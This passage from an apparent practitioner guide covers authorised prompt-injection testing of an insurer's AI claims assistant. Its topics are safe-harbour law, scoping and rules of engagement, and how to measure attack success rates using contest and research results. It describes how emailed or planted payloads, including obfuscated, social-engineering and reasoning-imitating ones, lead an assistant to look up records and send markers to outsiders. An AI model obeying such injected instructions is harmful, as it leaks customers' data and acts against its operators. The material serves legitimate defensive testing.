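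Adopting the statement does not change which systems a programme covers. An insurer could display HackerOne's safe-harbour badge and still leave its claims assistant off the list of systems researchers may test. New programmes get the older statement by default but have to choose the AI one, so a researcher should check which badge a programme displays. Anthropic's closed disclosure programme, for example, carried the older protection, and the field for the AI version was blank. The bounty that replaced it may have different terms.

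HackerOne also argues that neither side should decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that a company should not withdraw protection retroactively. These principles are in its guidance but not in the short statement that companies adopt. Microsoft, by contrast, reserves "the sole right" in its own safe harbour to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith. It adds that asking beforehand counts significantly in the researcher's favour.

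### People the promise does not bind

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If an insurer has adopted HackerOne's safe harbour statement and a researcher's test email reaches an outside loss adjuster's AI assistant, the loss adjuster can still sue the researcher or call the police, as can any customer whose file is leaked.

Microsoft goes further than most in dealing with this risk. If a report affects another company, Microsoft may share its content without identifying the researcher, but only after telling the researcher and getting the other company's written commitment not to take legal action. It will not share the researcher's identity without written permission. If a third party sues anyway, Microsoft will take steps to make it known that the researcher complied with its policy. These promises do not guarantee protection, however. Microsoft warns that a court could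 order it to disclose a report, and its safe harbour excludes issues arising from third-party complaints.

Prosecutors are also free to disregard a company's promise not to sue. Park and Albert explain that the government brings criminal charges, so a company that changes its mind about a researcher cannot simply withdraw them. The policy's wording can still matter a great deal, because a bare promise not to sue may leave the act unauthorised. Microsoft instead calls research that complies with its policy "authorized" under the CFAA, and both HackerOne statements use the same word. Since the offences depend on a lack of authorisation, that word gives the researcher a defence on the facts, at least for the company's own systems.

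### The Justice Department's charging policy

On 19 May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges where the evidence shows good-faith security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the department's definition of such research, which closely resembles the one in HackerOne's older statement. The researcher must access a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. Someone who finds a flaw to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

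The policy is guidance to the department's own lawyers. A defendant cannot enforce it in court, and a later administration can revise it. State prosecutors, foreign prosecutors and private companies don't have to follow it. It therefore gives researchers less protection than the statutory defences in Belgium and Portugal, but it covers more kinds of test because it doesn't set detailed conditions.

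How the department's language applies to AI is partly uncertain. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked for further guidance, and in January 2026 it was presenting its own safe harbour as a way for industry to proceed without that guidance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the word "security". For example, a researcher who checks whether a chatbot gives worse answers to women is looking for a serious flaw, but it isn't clear that this counts as a security flaw.

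An injection that could make the claims assistant leak customer records fits the definition much better. The requirement to avoid harm is harder to meet, because an outsider can't see which tools the assistant has or whether its mail goes to a loss adjuster, and can't plant a fake record in the insurer's database. As in Belgium and Portugal, a researcher's claim of good faith is much stronger if the payload is only an instruction to output a harmless string.

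### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Like the CFAA, Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) applies to security research. It prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as passwords or encryption on software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's recommendation. Security research already had a temporary exemption, and in the 2024 round campaigners asked for another that would cover AI research more widely.

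Their supporters included the Hacking Policy Council (HPC), an industry group, and a group of academics represented by Shayne Longpre and others. In the *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024), they backed an exemption for good-faith research into the trustworthiness of AI, "not limited to security or safety". They stressed that terms of service alone are not a technical protection measure, and that researchers faced several technical barriers besides losing an account.

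The Copyright Office refused to support an exemption in October 2024. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office thought an exemption unnecessary partly because Section 1201 doesn't apply to common techniques in this research. A researcher threatened with legal action over one of those techniques can cite that view, but it is not an exemption, and other techniques may still break the law.

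Section 1201 of the DMCA, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, probably matters less for testing the claims assistant than the CFAA does. A customer record consists largely of facts, which copyright does not protect, and a planted email probably does not bypass a technical lock. The case might be stronger against a tester who extracts a long system prompt, because its author could claim copyright in the text. OpenEvidence made a Section 1201 claim against Doximity, but a ruling on it is now unlikely. Microsoft waives DMCA claims for bypassing protections on its applications that are within its bounty's scope.

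The 2024 decision covers three years, so the next regular set of exemptions is due in October 2027. HackerOne's guidance for 2026 still cites the proposal to exempt AI research as a recommendation. Researchers who intend to bypass encryption, or any other measure that actually controls access to an AI product, should check which rule is in force when they start.

### Researchers' complaints and companies' reasons

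Longpre and colleagues published the main criticism of the companies' policies in March 2024, before most of the programmes in the table existed in their present form. They examined seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. The companies' terms prohibited tests of most sensitive flaws, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

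The paper describes how this changes what people study. Some researchers delayed their work until they had seen what happened to others, or chose milder attacks to avoid trouble. Some shared results only with close contacts because they didn't know whether they could publish. Others believed they needed a friend inside the company to get into its researcher access programme. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, which explain the complaints well but don't show how common they were.

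The authors asked companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. They recognised that the terms also deter people with bad intentions, so they suggested that companies let trusted universities or charities vouch for researchers, or offer a proper appeal to anyone they suspend. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* repeated the finding about the seven developers, but it drew on the same review, so it is not independent confirmation.

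In its account of its first year of AI bounties, Google said it had received more than 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000. About one in six reports led to a fix. Google excluded jailbreaks for three reasons. They usually affect only the user's own session, so the harm is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be an unlimited number of them.

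Google's staff also had trouble reproducing reported attacks. When an attack failed, they could not tell whether the report was wrong, they had made a mistake, or the attack worked only about once in a hundred tries. That makes OpenAI's requirement of a 50% success rate easier to understand, even though it excludes some dangerous payloads. Companies must also sort through more and more machine-written reports, and Microsoft can remove participants who submit many findings that no human has checked.

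These are decent reasons for not paying for every jailbreak, but much weaker reasons for forbidding people to look for jailbreaks or closing their accounts, the practices Longpre and colleagues mainly objected to. Google partly accepted the distinction. It wrote that "we buy bugs, not silence" and pointed to exceptions for educational and scientific work in its usage policy.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now reward some findings specific to AI, and organisations can adopt a standard legal promise that covers unintended outcomes as well as security flaws. Some jailbreaks now qualify too, through Anthropic's scheme for universal ones and OpenAI's occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. OpenAI still chooses which applicants can join its campaigns, so they do little for a researcher who thinks the choice is unfair.

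Protection for researchers' accounts has changed much less. HackerOne's AI statement contains no promise to keep them open. Microsoft may interrupt an attack even if it is part of a valid test, and may suspend accounts that break its rules. Identifiable test accounts help staff recognise a researcher, but they don't oblige anyone to restore access after an automatic suspension.

### Reading a policy before testing the claims assistant

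Suppose the insurer now publishes a bounty, adopts HackerOne's AI statement and invites reports about its claims assistant. Before sending anything, the policyholder from the start of this section should:

1. Find the assistant by name in the list of systems, check that the programme is open, and save a dated copy of every page that forms part of the policy.
2. Look for a sentence that authorises the act itself. "We welcome reports about our assistant" is an invitation to report, and may not cover sending hostile instructions to the claims inbox.
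3. Compare the planned email with the banned acts. A ban on social engineering could catch a payload that reads like a note from a colleague, and a ban on false information could catch an invented claim.
4. Ask the insurer for a test mailbox with forwarding switched off, since an outsider can't trace where an email to the ordinary inbox will go.
5. Choose an effect that involves nobody else's data, such as a unique string in the assistant's reply. If the test needs a customer record, the insurer should supply a fake one.
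6. Read the reward terms last, including any success rate the insurer requires, and agree on the number of attempts.

If a clause is unclear, the policyholder should ask the insurer through the programme's official contact, keep the answer, and not treat a lack of reply as agreement.

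## Writing the scope and rules of engagement

A published policy offers every outsider the same terms, but an insurer and the firm it hires can write terms for a single test. Most will start from a template designed for attacks on networks. The best-known American one is in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). The guide advises the parties to identify the permitted systems by IP address, the number that locates a machine on a network, and to list excluded systems by address and preferably also by name. It is 18 years old, but GSA, the agency that buys services for the US government, still lists it as a reference in its contract material, *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*.

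### Why a list of addresses fails

Defining the scope as a list of addresses works if the tester has to connect to a machine to attack it. With an injected email, the tester connects to one machine and the effect happens on another. Suppose the insurer permits tests of its mail server and claims assistant but excludes the customer database. The tester emails a payload, which causes the assistant to open the database with its own credentials and send a record to the tester. The tester never connected to the database, so they followed the list, but they now have a record from it.

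The payload may also be at an unlisted address but affect a listed system. If a tester posts a hostile comment on another company's page about repair costs, the comment is on an unlisted server, but the assistant that reads it is listed. Readers of the contract could disagree about whether it forbids the comment or allows it as a test of the assistant. The reverse happens if an email arrives at a listed mail server and a forwarding rule passes it to the loss adjuster's assistant, which is unlisted.

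Other parts of NIST's guide are more useful. In its template, the parties describe the limits of the test in terms of actions and expected outcomes, and agree what happens to any files the tester creates. The guide also says the owner of an outside network should usually consent in writing. But the template has no entry for data channels, and the guide discusses email mainly as a way to deceive people.

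### Five items for each test

A scope for injection testing should answer five questions:

1. Who writes the payload? Name each tester and the account or address they will use.
2. Into which channel? Be specific. "The shared document store" could mean thousands of folders, so name the one the tester may use.
3. Which system may read it? List every AI system on the traced route that has permission to read the payload, and cut off the others.
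4. Which effect is allowed? Name the tool action, the data it may touch and where the output may go. "Demonstrate data theft" is too vague, but "look up a fake record and email its marker to the tester" is clear.
5. What must somebody remove afterwards? List the copies, who deletes each one, by what date, and how they will check.

Of the earlier examples, the comment on the repair-cost page fails the second of these questions, the loss adjuster's assistant fails the third, and the excluded database fails the fourth. Anything the answers don't allow is forbidden, so nobody has to predict and ban every bad idea.

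Each test needs its own set of answers. If one document lists two channels and two effects without pairing them, a tester may assume that an effect allowed for an email is also allowed for an uploaded file, which other staff may read.

The parties should still record the addresses the firm sends from. NIST's guide suggests that administrators can set monitoring systems to ignore a tester's machines. In an injection test, that setting should only silence alerts. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends that test inputs pass through the same filters and detectors as in production, since an attacker would face them too. If the firm has to route its emails around the spam filter because the vendor refused permission, the firm should state this in the results.

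### What the newer guides contribute

In its guide to testing generative AI, OWASP (2025) asks for a scope that covers the models and systems, the types of test and the exclusions. Its rules of engagement include escalation, emergency procedures, data handling, rollback and "necessary permissions from stakeholders". These are mostly headings without detail, so the parties have to work out whose permission is necessary. OWASP also tells testers to cover every input path, including data that the system retrieves from a store, but it does not address permission to test those paths.

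OWASP's *AI security testing* covers data channels in the most detail. It tells testers to list every external input and to plant documents the way a real attacker could, for example by editing a wiki, uploading to a shared drive, commenting on a ticket or using a web page that the system crawls. It recommends checking that a planted document appears in the system's search results before testing whether the model obeys it. A scope can follow the same order and allow a harmless document first. But the advice on planting documents does not mention whose permission a crawled page needs or who takes it down.

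Version 1.0 of a third OWASP guide, the *AI Testing Guide*, came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The guide's contents list includes separate tests for indirect prompt injection, limits on agents and plugin boundaries, but none of the titles mentions authorisation or rules of engagement.

OWASP has since released a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which was open for public comment in July 2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it, describes eight phases. Testers set the rules of engagement in the first phase and map the data flows in the third. That order is risky for injection testing, because a firm could sign the rules before it knows which systems will read its payloads. The firm should trace the payloads' route first, or sign a provisional scope that allows only harmless messages until then.

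The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) includes an annex on carrying out tests and a supplement of sample documents that an insurer could adapt.

### Accounts and fake records

The firm can write from outside accounts to imitate a stranger, or from accounts inside the insurer to imitate a colleague. Testing the document store usually requires an inside account. NIST's guide says that testers should not share administrator accounts and that the organisation should disable or delete those accounts when testing ends. The same makes sense for the accounts that send test emails. If two testers share an address, the insurer may be unable to tell which of them sent an email that caused a problem.

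Testers can put the fake customer records in the live database or in a copy. Scarfone and colleagues recommend considering a separate system with false data if a test could expose personal information, but warn that such systems usually differ from live ones in ways that hide flaws. OWASP says the model version, instructions, tools and permissions should match production. A reasonable compromise is to match all four and connect the assistant to a copy of the database that contains only fake customers.

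If the fake records have to go into the live database, the insurer should flag them so that other software ignores them. Otherwise the finance department may set aside money for a fake claim. Each record also needs its own marker so that the firm can tell which one leaked. Without fake records, the firm can prove a leak only by taking a real customer's file.

### Limits on volume

Contracts for conventional security testing also limit the volume of testing. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, from the testing firm Praetorian, limits testers to one attempt per account per hour when they try common passwords across many accounts.

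The clause should limit tool calls and the amount the firm may spend on the model, as well as the number of messages. One email can set off a dozen tool calls, and the AI assistant may read it again whenever a claims handler asks for a summary. With only a message limit, a test could delay genuine claims or cause the model provider to suspend the insurer's account.

A very low message limit leaves too few attempts for each payload, and one that fails at first may work later. The 2025 OWASP guide gives the example of flagging a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts. If the firm tries every payload 15 times, 200 messages are enough for 13 payloads. If it tries 200 payloads once each instead, it will probably dismiss some that work one time in ten.

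### Allowed and forbidden tool actions

NIST's guide says the plan should state prohibited activities in a way that "leaves no room for interpretation". That is harder when a model chooses the actions, because a tester who agrees not to ask for a payment still can't promise that the assistant won't make one.

The clause should therefore say what a payload may request and, separately, what software will block whatever the model does. For each tool, the insurer can choose to:

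- let it run normally
- let it run only on fake data
- record the call without carrying it out
- disconnect it

Recording the call without executing it suits payments and deletions, because the firm can see that the payload led to the call and nobody loses money. But the model then receives a prepared answer from the tool, and an odd answer may change what it does next.

OWASP warns that controls that exist only in an assistant's standing instructions are not enforced against injection. If an insurer's scope forbids payments but the ban is written only into those instructions, with no software to block payments, the first payload that works could cause one.

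### Personal data met by accident

The parties have to decide what a tester does on seeing a real person's data. Keeping everything leaves the customer's data on the firm's laptops. Deleting it at once protects the customer but may destroy the evidence of what leaked. The insurer may need that evidence quickly, since EU and UK data-protection law generally gives it 72 hours to notify the regulator of a reportable breach.

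The tester should usually stop reading, call the insurer's privacy contact and keep one encrypted copy until the insurer has taken its own. The tester then deletes the copy and confirms the deletion in writing. Without an agreed procedure, the tester has to choose alone between destroying evidence and holding a file without permission. The clause should also cover the firm's AI tools, because pasting the reply into an outside model for analysis discloses the data again.

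### Material that stays in memory or an index

Deleting a payload from the document store may not remove it from the assistant. Many assistants search an index that holds copies of passages from the documents, and some also keep notes between sessions. OWASP recommends checking that deleting a document also removes it from the index and any cached search results. NIST's template covers only files that testers create, but the insurer's own systems make most of these copies.

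The insurer can forbid tests that write to memory or the index, restore the whole system from a saved version afterwards, or remove the copies of the payloads one by one. Restoring is thorough, but it erases any genuine work done since the save, so it best suits a test copy of the system. If staff remove the payloads one by one, they should then search for each payload's unique string and ask the assistant a question that used to retrieve it. They usually can't edit backups, so they should note which ones contain payloads and repeat the clean-up after restoring any of them.

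If the scope leaves this out, a forgotten payload could steer the assistant's answer to a genuine claimant months after the firm has finished.

### Chains that reach another system

For each connection from the assistant to another AI system, the clause should specify whether the insurer will disable that connection during the test or include the other system in the test with its owner's written permission.

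The clause should also ban payloads that ask the assistant to copy or forward them. The firm can add a test number and a phone number to each email's technical header, so that a stranger who receives the email can find out what it is. The firm should first check that the application doesn't pass headers to the model, which might respond differently to an email labelled as a test.

Without such a clause, a tester who sees a marker come back from the loss adjuster's assistant may treat it as an impressive finding and send the payload again.

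### Contacts and logs

NIST's guide recommends a main and an alternate contact on each side. An injection test also needs someone who can disconnect the assistant's tools at short notice, and a contact at the model provider in case it suspends the account. The claims handlers who might see the test emails, or at least their security team, need to know whom to call. Otherwise, a handler may report one as phishing, and the mail vendor may start blocking the firm.

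The guide's minimum log records the date and time, the tester, the machines at both ends, the tool, the command and any comments. For an injected email, the machine at the other end is only the mail server, so the log must also include the payload's version and unique string, the channel, the time the assistant read it, the model version and every tool call that followed. The assistant may read the email days after it is sent, and the insurer may have changed the assistant's instructions in between.

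The firm can record only what it sends and receives, so the insurer has to log the rest. The 2025 OWASP guide recommends logs that nobody can alter, covering prompts at every stage. If the insurer keeps no logs and no marker comes back, the firm can't tell whether the spam filter caught the email, the model ignored it or a block on outgoing mail stopped the reply. The insurer should also keep the logs away from any AI tool that might summarise them, since that tool would read the payloads too.

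### Stopping and restarting

Scarfone and colleagues say the plan should state when testing stops and who may restart it. The firm can usually stop a network test by switching off its tools, but in an injection test, the emails it has already sent stay in the mailbox, and the assistant may read one an hour later. Stopping an injection test therefore has to include moving unread payloads out of the assistant's reach and, if there is any doubt, disconnecting the assistant's tools.

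Useful triggers for stopping the test include real personal data in a reply, a message to an unlisted address, a marker in an unlisted system, delays to genuine claims and a warning from the model provider. Anyone on either side should be able to stop the test, but only a named person at the insurer should be able to restart it, after somebody has found the cause. If the contract only requires the firm to stop testing on request, its payloads can keep working after it has complied.

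### Changes in the middle of a test

Testers often find something that makes them want to go beyond the plan. NIST's guide tells them to keep to it unless they get specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it or the person in charge. Widening an injection test may also need other signatures, such as the folder owner's if the firm wants to test the document store.

The parties can save time by writing optional tests in advance, each with its own five answers and signatures, and starting one only when both sides confirm it. A change that narrows the scope should take effect as soon as the firm receives it, but should not make earlier work a breach. When GitLab revised the rules of its bounty programme, it similarly committed to honouring the policy under which researchers had begun.

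Testing should also pause whenever the assistant changes. If the insurer adds a payment tool during the test, a payload that could previously only read records may now be able to move money, and the earlier results no longer describe the current system.

### A specimen scope for the insurer

The scope below covers one test of the email channel. It assumes the firm has traced the route and obtained permission from the mail vendor, model provider and cloud host.

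| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who writes | Two named testers, each using one email address that the firm owns |
| Channel | One test mailbox, which accepts email only from those two addresses. At most 200 messages in total and 20 in any hour, from 9 to 20 November 2026 |
| Who may read | The claims assistant, with its production model and instructions, and the mail vendor's filter. The insurer switches off forwarding and keeps other AI tools out of the mailbox |
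| Allowed effect | Looking up any of 20 fake customers in a copy of the database, and sending email to one address that the firm owns. The insurer's software blocks all other recipients and all changes to records or memory |
| Success | A marker from a fake record arrives at the firm's address |
| Removal | By 27 November, the insurer deletes the messages, fake records and index entries, then searches for every marker and payload string. The firm deletes its copies once the insurer accepts the report |
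| Stopping | Either side may stop the test at any time. Real personal data, or a payload or marker in an unlisted system, stops it at once. Only the insurer's head of security may restart it |
| Changes | Written agreement from everyone who signed for the affected systems |

The assistant can still read the shared document store and its usual web pages during the test, because it uses both when handling claims. The firm is not allowed to add anything to either. Thirteen payloads at 15 attempts each would use 195 messages, leaving five harmless emails to check the route.

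The definition of success is narrow so that nobody has to judge whether a reply looks suspicious. But a payload that triggers a look-up and gets no further has still steered the assistant, so the firm should record it separately. The 2025 OWASP guide also cautions that a simple count of successes and failures may not be enough. The report should list the document store, web pages and misleading claim summaries as untested.

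### Borderline cases

A claims handler with access to the test mailbox finds one of the payload emails odd and forwards it to a colleague, whose ordinary inbox the live assistant also reads. When the assistant reads the forwarded copy, that reading is outside the scope even though the text is the same, because the new sender is not one of the two testers and the colleague's inbox is not the test mailbox.

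The firm hasn't broken the scope if its payload didn't ask for forwarding and the handler forwarded the email unprompted. If the payload encouraged the reader to pass the email on, the firm has broken the scope, because forwarding is not an allowed effect. In either case, the test stops while the insurer finds and removes the copy. The live assistant can access real customers' records, so a request for a fake customer's record might return that of a real customer with a similar name. Any marker that arrives because of the forwarded copy doesn't count as a success, although the insurer will want to know that its staff forward suspicious emails.

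The assistant reads reviews of local builders on a public site when it checks repair quotes, so a tester posts a review there containing a payload. The payload works, and a marker from a fake record arrives at the firm's address.

This is a clear breach, although the result meets the definition of success. The scope allows payloads only in the test mailbox, and the review site's owner has not agreed to the test. The scope has no list of banned places, so the tester can't argue that the site was missing from one. The firm should tell the insurer, ask the site to remove the review and leave the result out of its count. To test the same risk properly, the parties could add an imitation review page that only the insurer's assistant can reach.

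If the tester had merely found someone else's payload in a review, there would be no breach. The payload might be a real attack, so the firm should report it to the insurer immediately and stop testing the assistant in the meantime.

If one of the firm's permitted emails produces a reply that names a real customer rather than one of the 20 fake ones, the data is out of scope, even though the sender, channel, assistant and receiving address are all in scope. The tester didn't breach the scope by sending the email, but would breach it by sending the email again to see what else comes out.

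The test stops while the insurer, not the firm, traces the name. It may have come from an old letter in the document store that the assistant could still read, or from a real record left in the database copy by mistake. The model may also have invented a name that happens to belong to a policyholder. If so, the test can restart after little more than a note in the log. If the name came from a real letter or record, an emailed instruction can extract customer information. The firm should report that as a serious finding, even if no marker arrived and the attempt counts as a failure under the scope.

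## Running the test and counting the results

The scope limits what the testers may do but doesn't set the order. They should start on a copy of the claims assistant, where a payload that does more than intended can reach only invented customers. They need the live system for anything they can't test on the copy.

1. The insurer builds a copy with the production model, instructions and tools. It connects the copy to fake customer records, invented documents and a mail server that delivers nothing outside the test.
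2. The testers send ordinary claims and compare the copy's summaries with the live assistant's. If the copy can't cope with a burst pipe, its response to a payload means little.
3. They send payloads that ask only for a harmless string.
4. They send payloads that ask for a marker held in a fake customer record.
5. The insurer opens a test mailbox on the production system. Using test accounts and fake records only, the testers repeat the payloads that worked and a sample of those that failed.

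The failures are worth repeating on the live system because a copy can produce failures that the live system would prevent, or miss ones that it would allow. In *GreyZone* (2026), researchers tested AI applications on local copies and simulated some of the outside services. This made the experiments repeatable, but they acknowledge that it may have left out behaviour or restrictions found in deployed systems. The insurer's live document store, for instance, may hold old letters that change what the assistant retrieves alongside a payload.

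### Asking for something harmless

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, a public contest that ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, is a good model of a harmless test. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant whose mailbox held only synthetic messages (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). In most levels, they had to make it send one fixed word to one fixed address. In the hardest level, they had to obtain an invented profit forecast from another email. Microsoft wanted to give people "a safe yet realistic environment" to practise in (*Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge*, 2025).

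A harmless goal can also make the measurement cleaner. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave their payloads goals that were unrelated to the user's request and usually harmless. In one scenario, an assistant books a tutoring session and the payload is meant to make it record some blood-pressure readings. They reasoned that a model may refuse to steal a file because it recognises theft, so the refusal doesn't show whether it would obey a stranger's instructions in general.

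Testing with a harmless string may exaggerate the risk of theft, because a model that repeats an odd word might still refuse to send out a customer's file. A fake record that looks real to the model tests for theft better, so the testers need both kinds of payload.

The string in step 3 can also give a false positive. If the assistant acknowledges claims by quoting them, its reply will include any string in the email, whether or not the payload worked. The testers can avoid this by asking for the string in a form that ordinary quoting wouldn't produce. Step 4 doesn't have this problem because the marker is in the fake record, not the email.

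Testers should draw payloads from several classes, since a defence that stops one class may miss another. Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted the contest emails into direct instructions, obfuscation (hiding the instruction in another language or altered characters) and social engineering that reads like ordinary work mail. Other payloads imitate official rules or the model's own reasoning. In a later competition, payloads that imitated the model's reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3% (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The next two classes were at 4.1% and 4.0%, and most of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the ranking is a weak guide to other systems. The test log can identify each payload by its class and a reference number, with the text itself in a restricted file.

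### Showing that the payload caused the effect

Besides the entries agreed in the rules of engagement, the log should record the model's settings and everything else the assistant read in the same run. In LLMail-Inject, GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack when it had only two emails to summarise. Attackers succeeded more often with longer mailboxes, so a payload that fails in a nearly empty test mailbox might work in a fuller one.

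The log also needs to show how far each payload got. In the contest's first phase, participants sent about 371,000 emails, and the assistant's search retrieved 362,000 of them. About 180,000 of those got past the detectors. Of these, 7,200 made the assistant call its email tool. 6,100 of those calls had the right address, and 3,000 also had the right content. Less than 1% of the emails sent fully succeeded, but the detectors also caught 21,400 that would otherwise have done so. An organiser who recorded only the final successes could have credited the model with stopping attacks that the detectors had caught.

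To show that a payload caused an effect, testers need control runs. For each payload, they send a matching claim in which a neutral passage of about the same length replaces the instruction. They alternate the two versions and restore the assistant to the same starting state before each run. If the marker arrives in 12 of 20 payload runs and in none of 20 control runs, the payload almost certainly caused it. If the marker also arrives in 11 of the control runs, the assistant often sends it without the instruction.

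Automatic checks for success need controls for the same reason. In *CT0* (2026), researchers replaced injected text with a neutral passage, and one of their checks still reported a match for both models they compared. That check looked for a particular tool call, which the models evidently sometimes made without the injected text.

Testers should write down what counts as success before the first trial. Dziemian and colleagues used software to check whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored whether the agent's reply hid it from the user. The insurer would want to know both. A leak is harmful even if the summary shows it, but the claims handler might then report it.

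A failed run supports only a narrow conclusion, which in *GreyZone* is that the researchers did not verify the violation they were looking for under the conditions they tested. An assistant that never emails the marker may still have said that a doubtful claim was sound.

### Working out the success rate

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which a payload produced the effect tested for. Because the model's responses vary, a single trial is not enough to estimate how often a payload works, and even 20 trials give only a rough estimate.

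If a payload works in 12 of 20 trials, the observed rate is 60%. The true rate is what the testers would find if they could repeat the trial indefinitely under the same conditions. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such experiments. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), then:

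centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 successes in 20 trials, the centre is 0.696 ÷ 1.192, or 0.584, and the half-width is 0.235 ÷ 1.192, or 0.197. The interval for the payload's success rate therefore runs from about 39% to 78%.

When no attempt succeeds, the useful figure is the highest true success rate consistent with that result. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *r*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is 4.9%, so a payload that works almost one time in twenty could still fail all 60 attempts.

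| Successes | Observed rate | True rates the result allows, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 0 of 15 | 0% | up to 18% (one-sided limit) |
| 0 of 60 | 0% | up to 4.9% (one-sided limit) |

A researcher who wants to be confident of meeting OpenAI's 50% rule therefore needs 15 successes in 20 trials, because 14 put the lower limit just under 50%. Some researchers already publish their intervals. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often AI agents pass tests illegitimately, gives a Wilson interval of about 4% to 21% for a rate of 10% (5 cases in 50).

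The formulas assume that trials are independent. If the testers put 20 payloads in one mailbox and the assistant summarises them together, that is one trial, not 20. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, an early payload can affect later runs, so the testers have to clear the notes before each run.

Choosing the best of several payloads also inflates its measured success rate. Suppose a firm tries 13 payloads 15 times each, and every one has a true success rate of 20%. There is a 56% chance that at least one will succeed six or more times, and the firm might then report a rate of 40% or higher. To avoid this, it should retest the best payload and report only the results of the new trials.

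Retests and controls use up messages. Within the specimen scope's limit of 200, the firm could try seven payloads ten times each, retest the best one 60 times and send 60 matching controls, which leaves ten ordinary emails for checking the route. The firm would learn much more about the payload it reports, but it would try fewer payloads and have about a one-in-three chance of missing a payload that works 10% of the time.

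### Repeated attempts and new models

If each email an attacker sends succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A payload that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 emails and a 95% chance in 60.

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some targets are harder than others. The share of attempts that succeed can therefore be very different from the share of scenarios that somebody eventually breaks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of the 13 models, yet participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

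The number of attempts before the first success also matters, because a defence that forces an attacker to send hundreds of emails gives the insurer's security staff more chance to notice. LLMail-Inject teams that eventually solved a level first sent an average of 89 failed emails against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as a judge. These averages exclude teams that gave up, and the numbers varied enormously between teams.

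Results also go out of date when the model changes. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on several models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. An attack often failed when they ran it again, even on the model where it had first succeeded. Settings may matter too, since the same attacks worked 35% of the time on one version of Kimi K2 and 30% of the time on a version that reasons before it answers.

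The insurer should therefore save the payloads and rerun them, with controls, whenever the provider updates the model or the insurer changes the assistant's instructions or tools. Even if the old payloads stop working, someone may still be able to write new ones that work.

### Large exercises and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set gives every system the same payloads, written in advance. An adaptive attacker sees the result of each attempt and changes the next one. Large authorised exercises since the end of 2024 have used both people and AI agents as adaptive attackers.

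In the newest results, Kurakin and colleagues report that older fixed sets of attacks had largely stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from a public competition also succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To test whether the problem was solved, the researchers had 16 AI agents in eight teams devise attacks. The agents shared notes, studied each other's best attempts and received a score after every try.

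Against these agents, Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant of seven models. It withstood every attempt in 87 of 100 scenarios when the agents had 150 tries at each, but in only 66 when they used their full budget of up to 320. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, withstood every attempt in one scenario each. Agents running on weaker Gemini models almost never beat Argon within 150 tries, so a firm that tested with them would have reported near-perfect resistance.

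These figures don't measure the risk to a deployed product. The researchers switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models, and the attacker received a score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing an insurer would not. The 66% figure comes from 100 scenarios, so its confidence interval is roughly 56% to 75%. In a smaller comparison with Google's outside safeguards left on, the swarm broke 6 of 80 scenarios in a version of Gemini and an existing automated attack broke 2, a difference too small to show which attacker was better.

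The older exercises used different attackers and counted different things, so their rates don't form a trend.

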